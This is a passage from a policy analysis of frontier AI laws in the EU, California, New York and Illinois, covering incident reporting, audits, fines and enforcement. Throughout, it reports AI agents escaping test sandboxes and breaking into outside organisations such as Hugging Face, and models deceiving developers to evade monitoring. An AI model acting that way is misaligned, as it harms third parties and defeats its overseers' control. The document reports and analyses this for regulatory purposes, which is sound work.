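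Although the documents were titled "Simple request for information", a developer would be taking a considerable risk by not answering. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes information requests under the Act as legally binding, but adds that companies may decline to answer simple requests about AI systems, meaning products built on models. For requests about the models themselves, Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply as well as for giving a misleading answer.

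The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for the whistleblower channel a year earlier. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the German site Heise. Without them, it would have to rely on developers' own claims or on outside testers.

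### Questions about escaped agents

Much of the enforcement so far concerns tests in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them of the break-ins before they became public (Foo, 2026). The companies' reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the companies submitted them within the five-day limit.

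Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, discussed the incidents with the scientific panel on 9 October. At a summit in Dublin the following week, she confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

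On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which ones affected Europe and how the companies had since changed their practices, following up on its earlier questions. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, a problem OpenAI had acknowledged with Astra. In an interview in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought developers did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

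That is a worrying admission three months into enforcement. Deadlines for reporting incidents only help if developers notice the incidents, and a regulator that learns of them from the newspaper cannot know how many it has missed. Virkkunen spoke of investigations only as a possible next step, although some news outlets described the requests as an investigation. The Commission has not announced a fine.

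She also described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires testing but does not mention outsiders, so Meta could reasonably argue that it may meet the duty with its own staff. The distinction makes little practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, because they signed the Code.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If an agent based on an unreleased model escapes from a test, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

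In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, read the law more narrowly. They argue that it does not cover testing and leaves Europeans "unprotected".

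The Commission has a decent argument, because the exclusion in Article 2 does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an agent attacking a real company is clearly operating outside the laboratory. But the developer did not plan a real-world test, and a court might be reluctant to apply a law about products to an accident involving an agent that nobody had put on sale.

The Commission could also rely on the Code when dealing with companies that signed it. They agreed to manage systemic risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to claim the benefits of signing and then argue that these commitments did not apply before release. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine them for breaking a commitment that went further than the Act.

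### A right of access with an American limit

Unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, the Commission has a legal right to examine a model. In the spring of 2026, before this right took effect, the Commission had trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos, while OpenAI offered access to one of its new models. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesman said it would ensure access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

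The New Indian Express reports that the EU tested Mythos only after months of delay following American export control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. The Commission can threaten to fine a developer, but the developer may be unable to hand over a model if its own government forbids it. Keeping the model off the European market would protect Europeans from some misuse, but not from an agent that attacks European computers from a data centre outside Europe.

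### The objections

Developers complain that the Code is burdensome and its terms are vague. The burden is real, since a Model Report covers everything from test samples to staff vetting, and developers must write a new one for their most capable models at least every six months if the models have changed. The Code's defenders can reply that the safety chapter applies to only a few companies, that smaller firms can file less detail, and that one report can cover several related models. The Commission also says that following the Code takes less work than proving compliance another way. The cost of this paperwork is a weak objection for companies that spend billions on computing.

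The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Developers must use "at least state-of-the-art" tests, and the glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so a developer could do everything that its most careful competitors do and still fall short. Defenders of the wording usually reply, correctly, that a fixed list of tests would be out of date within months. A group of signatories chaired by the AI Office is also supposed to ensure that everyone applies the Code the same way. But vague terms make it harder for the Commission to prove a breach, so it isn't clear that they are worse for developers than for the public.

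Leading developers are pushing for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. The outcome could matter a great deal because, under Article 55, developers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised European standard replaces it.

Civil society groups think enforcement has been too slow and relies too much on what companies say about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament also signed the letter.

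One defence of the delay is that the year without enforcement gave companies time to prepare with the AI Office's help. Mätzler describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. A preparation year was reasonable in 2025, but it meant nobody could enforce the rules as models became able to carry out serious cyberattacks. The Commission insists that the Act is "fully fit for purpose" and that it has already made companies hand over information, though its spokesman declined to give details.

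Staffing will limit how much the Commission can verify. The AI Office has about 125 employees for all its work. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 200 to implement the Act, including 100 in the safety unit. Benifei says the current number is nowhere near enough.

The public can verify even less, since it gets only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Some secrecy is justified, and the AI Office receives the unredacted version, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to answer basic questions. For example, Mistral signed the Code in 2025, but in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no safety framework from the company. Mistral may have filed one in confidence, have no model that requires one, or have broken its commitment.

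## California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. Outsiders can therefore read these frameworks, whereas they can't tell whether Mistral has filed one with the EU's AI Office. If a developer doesn't comply, the state can sue for a fine. The legislature left the content of the framework largely to the developer.

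### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had first tried to pass a tougher bill in 2024. It would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have sent their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. They would also have needed a way to switch their models off. The largest developers would also have had to accept outside audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

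Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers supported SB 1047, while Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, as Newsom argued, but the bill he signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The main difference between the two bills is what they require of developers above that threshold.

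SB 53 grew out of a working group that Newsom set up after the veto. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group based its principles on "trust but verify". Legislators removed much of the verification before the bill passed. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version with annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no such audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators also removed the attorney general's power to make rules under the law. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027.

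Industry groups still opposed the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) quotes the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, which complained that developers would spend time on "hypothetical risks". That objection is weaker now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten months after Newsom signed the law.

### Who has to do what

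The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hypothetical model in the European example used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so California's law would not cover it unless further training, such as 5 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, took the total above 10²⁶.

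The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it and comply with it |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
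| Risk from internal use | None | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Whistleblowers | No gagging or retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| False or misleading statements | Banned on catastrophic risk | Also banned on compliance with the framework |
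| Fine under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The revenue test leaves a gap, because money from investors isn't revenue. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train one of the most capable models in the world and not have to publish a framework. The last row is even odder, because smaller frontier developers must report incidents but the section on penalties covers only large ones. The attorney general might be able to use the state's general law against unlawful business practices instead.

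### What counts as catastrophic

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
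- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

California's list covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without human oversight. An attack that does $2 billion of damage would count if an agent carried it out alone, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model step by step. Europe's Code has no such condition, and it requires developers to consider large-scale manipulation, which is missing from California's list.

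California handled publicly available information better. A developer may disregard the risk from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its chatbot's help with a weapon by pointing to a rival's chatbot, as it could under Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe.

### The framework and the model report

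In its framework, a large developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
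- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure its own staff carry all this out
- managing risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

Most of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but it omits their central promise, since no item requires a developer to set a level of risk at which it would stop. The word "approaches" is also so broad that a company that seldom uses outside evaluators could arguably satisfy that item by saying so.

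The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission or have to announce the change beforehand, so it could loosen a rule and release a model weeks before telling the public about the change.

The rules on model reports are firmer. A developer must publish its report, which can be part of a system card, no later than the model's release. Google's 22-day delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be a breach, and calling the release "experimental" probably wouldn't excuse it. The law exempts access given to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate a model, but that purpose would be hard to claim for a product anyone could use.

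The report only has to summarise the risk assessments and their results. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security. They must generally explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years, so the attorney general could request it in a lawsuit.

### Reports the public doesn't see

Large developers send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. They do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable" schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, but they give the state some regular information about models that only a company's own staff use. Europe's AI Office, by contrast, doesn't receive a Model Report until a model goes on the market.

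California asks for much less about incidents. A developer must report four kinds:

- tampering with a model's weights, or access to or theft of them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

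Under SB 53, a developer might not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, even if the model was the most dangerous in the world and a foreign intelligence service stole it. In Europe, a signatory of the Code would have to report the theft within five days.

Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, federal authorities or the right people inside the company, or punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

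A large developer must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and report to its directors every quarter. These protections are serious but cover only a small group, so an engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for going to a journalist.

### How a company could break its own rules

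Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that if a model completes more than half of a set of hacking tasks, outside testers will get 20 working days to test it before release. A new model completes 60% of the tasks. A rival is about to launch, so the company gives the testers eight days, releases the model and states in the model report that it followed its framework.

The company has broken its framework, and a court can fine it up to $1 million for doing so. Its statement may be a second violation with a separate fine. The company could defend the statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith. That defence doesn't apply to breaking the framework, though the fine depends on how serious the breach was.

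If the company had instead promised outside testers "sufficient time" with models that show "significant" hacking ability, and then acted the same way, the attorney general would have to prove that eight days wasn't sufficient and that 60% was significant. The company would have a decent chance of winning. Even with the 20-day promise, it could have avoided the problem by changing the 20 days to eight before the release and publishing a justification within a month.

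SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because the state can punish them for breaking their commitments but can do little about commitments that are weak. The state can also fine a developer for failing to publish a compliant framework, though, and a framework with no thresholds would not comply. But the developer only has to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds, and the law doesn't require numbers.

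The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, while Europe can fine developers 3% of revenue or more. A large developer would probably worry more about a public finding that it had broken its commitments.

### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came in early February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to be treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required.

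The dispute was over safeguards against misalignment, which is misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models at the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had stated this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

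On OpenAI's reading, the case depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests had shown none, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified an unclear rule before the release.

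Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the rule wasn't ambiguous at all. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The critics seem to have the better argument. OpenAI wrote the rule and could have included a condition about autonomy. If the safety report changed the rule, OpenAI owed the public a modified framework and a justification. If the report only explained the rule, a court would still have to ask whether the original words support that explanation. A rule would barely constrain a developer that could decide what it meant on release day. OpenAI has a stronger defense against the claim that it made misleading statements, because it disclosed its interpretation and could say that it acted in good faith.

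No court has ruled on any of this. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### Two frameworks at one company

SB 53 does not create a public register of frameworks, so anyone comparing them has to visit each developer's website. OpenAI's framework under the law is its Frontier Governance Framework, which sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework.

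Having two documents could complicate enforcement, because the fine is for breaking the framework that the law requires. If a company publishes one document for the regulator and keeps other promises in a second, it can argue that the second is still voluntary. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the Preparedness Framework, so a similar complaint today might begin with a dispute over which document is binding. OpenAI could prevent that dispute by stating that both are.

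### What the state has received and done

The Office of Emergency Services has set up a website where developers and the public can submit incident reports, and developers can send their summaries on internal use. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the system but doesn't give the number of reports received. The first annual report on incidents, with anonymised and combined information, is due in 2027, so the public has no official figures yet for the law's first year.

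The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 showed how little developers have to report. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says OpenAI didn't have to report it, partly because the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to bring out such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

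Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, two require death or injury, and a third requires harm on a catastrophic scale. Under the fourth, OpenAI would have had to report the breach if its agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is at least arguable that they did, but the developer makes the first judgement. OpenAI said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the breach.

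In August, OpenAI asked California to tighten the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would improve the law, and it would also make OpenAI's competitors do work that OpenAI now had to do.

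Attorney General Rob Bonta had meanwhile opened a formal investigation of the breach. At the end of September, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about other cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. He described the breach as "one of 80 known incidents". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also alleges OpenAI misled the public about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified,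 and that it has worked openly to understand what happened.

Both of these legal grounds are much older than SB 53. Bonta is using them to ask a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation. SB 53's penalty section allows larger fines but doesn't provide for orders requiring a developer to fix anything. Since the Unfair Competition Law also covers illegal business practices, it might be a way to enforce SB 53 with court orders, though no court has tested this.

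### Trust without much verification

The best case for such a limited law is that legislators don't yet know what a stronger one should contain. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for later rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

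SB 53's approach is a reasonable start and has spread to similar laws in New York and Illinois, but it depends on checks that California has hardly begun to build. The law doesn't require any official to approve a framework, test a model or visit a developer. The state can read what companies send it, listen to whistleblowers and sue, but in practice it learns mostly what developers choose to tell it.

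The Carnegie report acknowledges much of this. It calls on California to build up its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". How well the law works will depend on decisions still to come, including how much detail the state expects in a framework and how it sorts through incident reports.

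Since the report was finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, both of which the law covers. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### Two laws on outside evaluators

In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills that move California towards independent checks on AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) includes the governor's summary of both. SB 813, by Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

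SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any. It also lets each developer decide who counts as an outside evaluator. The new laws should make that decision less arbitrary by giving the state a say in who is qualified to do the work. They don't appear to require frontier developers to hire outside evaluators, since the governor's experts were still recommending mandatory outside testing two months later.

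Registration also won't remove the main conflict of interest, which is that developers choose their own auditors and may choose different ones next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One remedy under consideration is to have state officials assign auditors to developers.

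### Back towards the vetoed bill

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some he vetoed in 2024. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Developer's plan, sent to the attorney general | Developer's framework, published and binding on it | Baseline standards set by the state |
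| Outside checks | Audits for the largest developers | Disclosure of any outside evaluation | Compulsory testing by licensed organisations |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to switch off its model | No requirement | Developer must show it can; the state can order it in an emergency |

The proposals would also cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, cover more kinds of incident, and protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. The state could limit the use of AI to design AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research.

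The proposed emergency power would let officials order the shutdown of dangerous AI models. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

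These limits seem sensible, but the power would be of little use without the other proposals. Officials can't show that a threat is imminent if they learn about it 15 days later, or if no one independent of the developer has examined the model. The licensed evaluators would therefore have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

All of this needs new legislation. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could still overrule the state, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

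## New York, Illinois and the federal proposals in the United States

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's frontier AI law, and their versions take effect on 1 January 2027. New York added an office that can write further rules, and Illinois added a yearly outside audit. Congress could override much of these state laws, and Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed federal rules that would do so.

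### How New York's law shrank

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She had negotiated a rewrite with legislators, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

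Under the version passed in June, a first violation could have cost a developer up to $10 million and a repeat up to $30 million. The rewrite cut both maximums by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the rewrite also replaced a test based on computing power with California's revenue test, so the heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million a year in revenue. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue is therefore exempt from those duties in New York, as it is in California.

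New York's 10²⁶ threshold, its definition of catastrophic risk and the ten subjects that a safety framework must cover all match California's. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's wording may help regulators, because a single vague sentence on outside evaluators would be less likely to comply. Neither state sets a minimum amount of outside evaluation.

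### Incident reports within three days

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without that second starting point, a company could delay its report by not finishing its investigation.

Suppose engineers find logs at noon on Monday suggesting that a model deceived them to get around their monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. The company must report this within 72 hours, by noon on Thursday, even if it needs another three weeks to work out what happened. It can amend the report later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic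 informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that this alert doesn't replace the 72-hour report.

New York also copied California's narrow list of incidents, so under its law it would have been just as debatable whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach.

### An office that can add rules

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of New York's Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's attorney general, DIGIT can make rules to implement its state's law. According to the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it can consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or to send it their frameworks. New York can therefore tighten its reporting rules without another vote in the legislature, but the Act doesn't let DIGIT forbid the release of a model.

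DIGIT also has more say over reports on internal use. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models their own staff use, normally every three months. A company in California can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to the change. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, but DIGIT can pass them to other government bodies. Its first public report, with anonymised information about incidents, is due in 2028.

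Under another new requirement, large developers must register with the state by 1 January, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026. After that deadline, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. They must also pay a share of DIGIT's costs.

DIGIT cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous, although registration resembles a licence. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models. A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of at least 50%. Anthropic, which went public in November, can therefore leave out nearly all its shareholders.

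DIGIT will publish the list of registered developers, so outsiders will at least know which companies accept that the law covers them. A developer that doesn't register faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register.

### New York's enforcers and testers

Only the attorney general can sue developers for failing to follow their frameworks, failing to file reports or making misleading statements, and only large developers face fines for these violations. On 17 November Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to lead enforcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Her office has encouraged AI company employees to come forward. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois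 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so employees facing retaliation would have to rely on other laws.

WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported in September that Hochul had named DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, and that more would follow. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports a state budget of $10.4 million for implementing the Act, which must also cover computer systems.

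The state can also draw on a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which Hochul opened alongside the portal. The Paypers (2026) reports that the centre will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Donors gave $30 million for the centre and the state added $25 million, according to SUNY (2026), the state university system. The RAISE Act doesn't require developers to give the centre their models, so it may depend on their consent for access, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

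Hochul is considering further measures, including an emergency mechanism to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 1 January 2028. A developer that qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to comply. California's legislators had removed this requirement from SB 53.

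Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini say the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's compliance with the whole Act and its internal controls for ensuring that compliance. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the developer had reported its incidents.

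Neither of these would test the model. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework. The audit doesn't establish how dangerous a model is or whether the safeguards are good enough.

An audit could still catch a breach that California might miss. If a developer promised outside testers 20 working days with a model and gave them eight, an auditor could ask when the testers got access, compare the dates with the framework and report the breach. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. In California, the attorney general might hear about the shortfall only if someone complained.

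If the developer had promised "sufficient time", the auditor would have much less to check. A developer could also pass every audit by setting its capability thresholds so high that no model reaches them. NYU Stern therefore argues that the audits will work only if companies publish concrete frameworks. Illinois has given companies another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The public may therefore learn that an auditor found a problem without learning enough to judge how serious it was.

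### Who could do the audit

An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but the *International AI Safety Report* found no standardised audits of safety frameworks. An accountancy firm might know how to gather evidence and document findings, but may at first have to work with a specialist such as METR, which knows how models behave. NYU Stern thinks that 2028 leaves enough time to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage people to develop standards and expertise.

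Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, explains that the audit fee is exempt if it doesn't depend on the result. The rule would bar a firm that owns shares in OpenAI from auditing it, but not a firm that hopes OpenAI will hire it again next year.

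That second conflict is the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described to California senators. Having the state assign auditors would ease that pressure more than another rule about shareholdings would.

### Federal tests under secret rules

The federal government also evaluates models before release, but outsiders cannot read the rules it uses. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. A group led by the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, was to write the framework for these tests, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

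CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished the framework by early August but still hadn't published it in September. Companies take part voluntarily. Neither they nor the government have to publish results or disclose which models the government examined. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive".

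The scheme focuses on cybersecurity. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, which cites Politico, it would cover only the top models from American developers, not cheaper ones. A cheaper model could therefore reach the same hacking ability a few months later without this review.

"Voluntary" may also overstate how free companies are to refuse. On 12 June, US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, and the government didn't lift the restrictions until 30 June. De Mooy thinks developers cooperate because they expect resistance to be worse for them. Other developers that saw what happened to Anthropic would have good reason to hand over a model when officials ask.

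De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with advanced cyber abilities, but wants them to publish the thresholds that trigger a review. Export rules for encryption once did this by stating the key lengths they covered, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Semafor's columnist is less troubled by the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide yet and that the main purpose is to give it a head start on abilities useful for attack and defence.

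De Mooy has the better argument. Developers could use a published threshold to see when they have to take part, but not to work out how to pass the test. If the government's methods are as immature as Semafor suggests, it would benefit from letting outside experts criticise them.

### The White House accord

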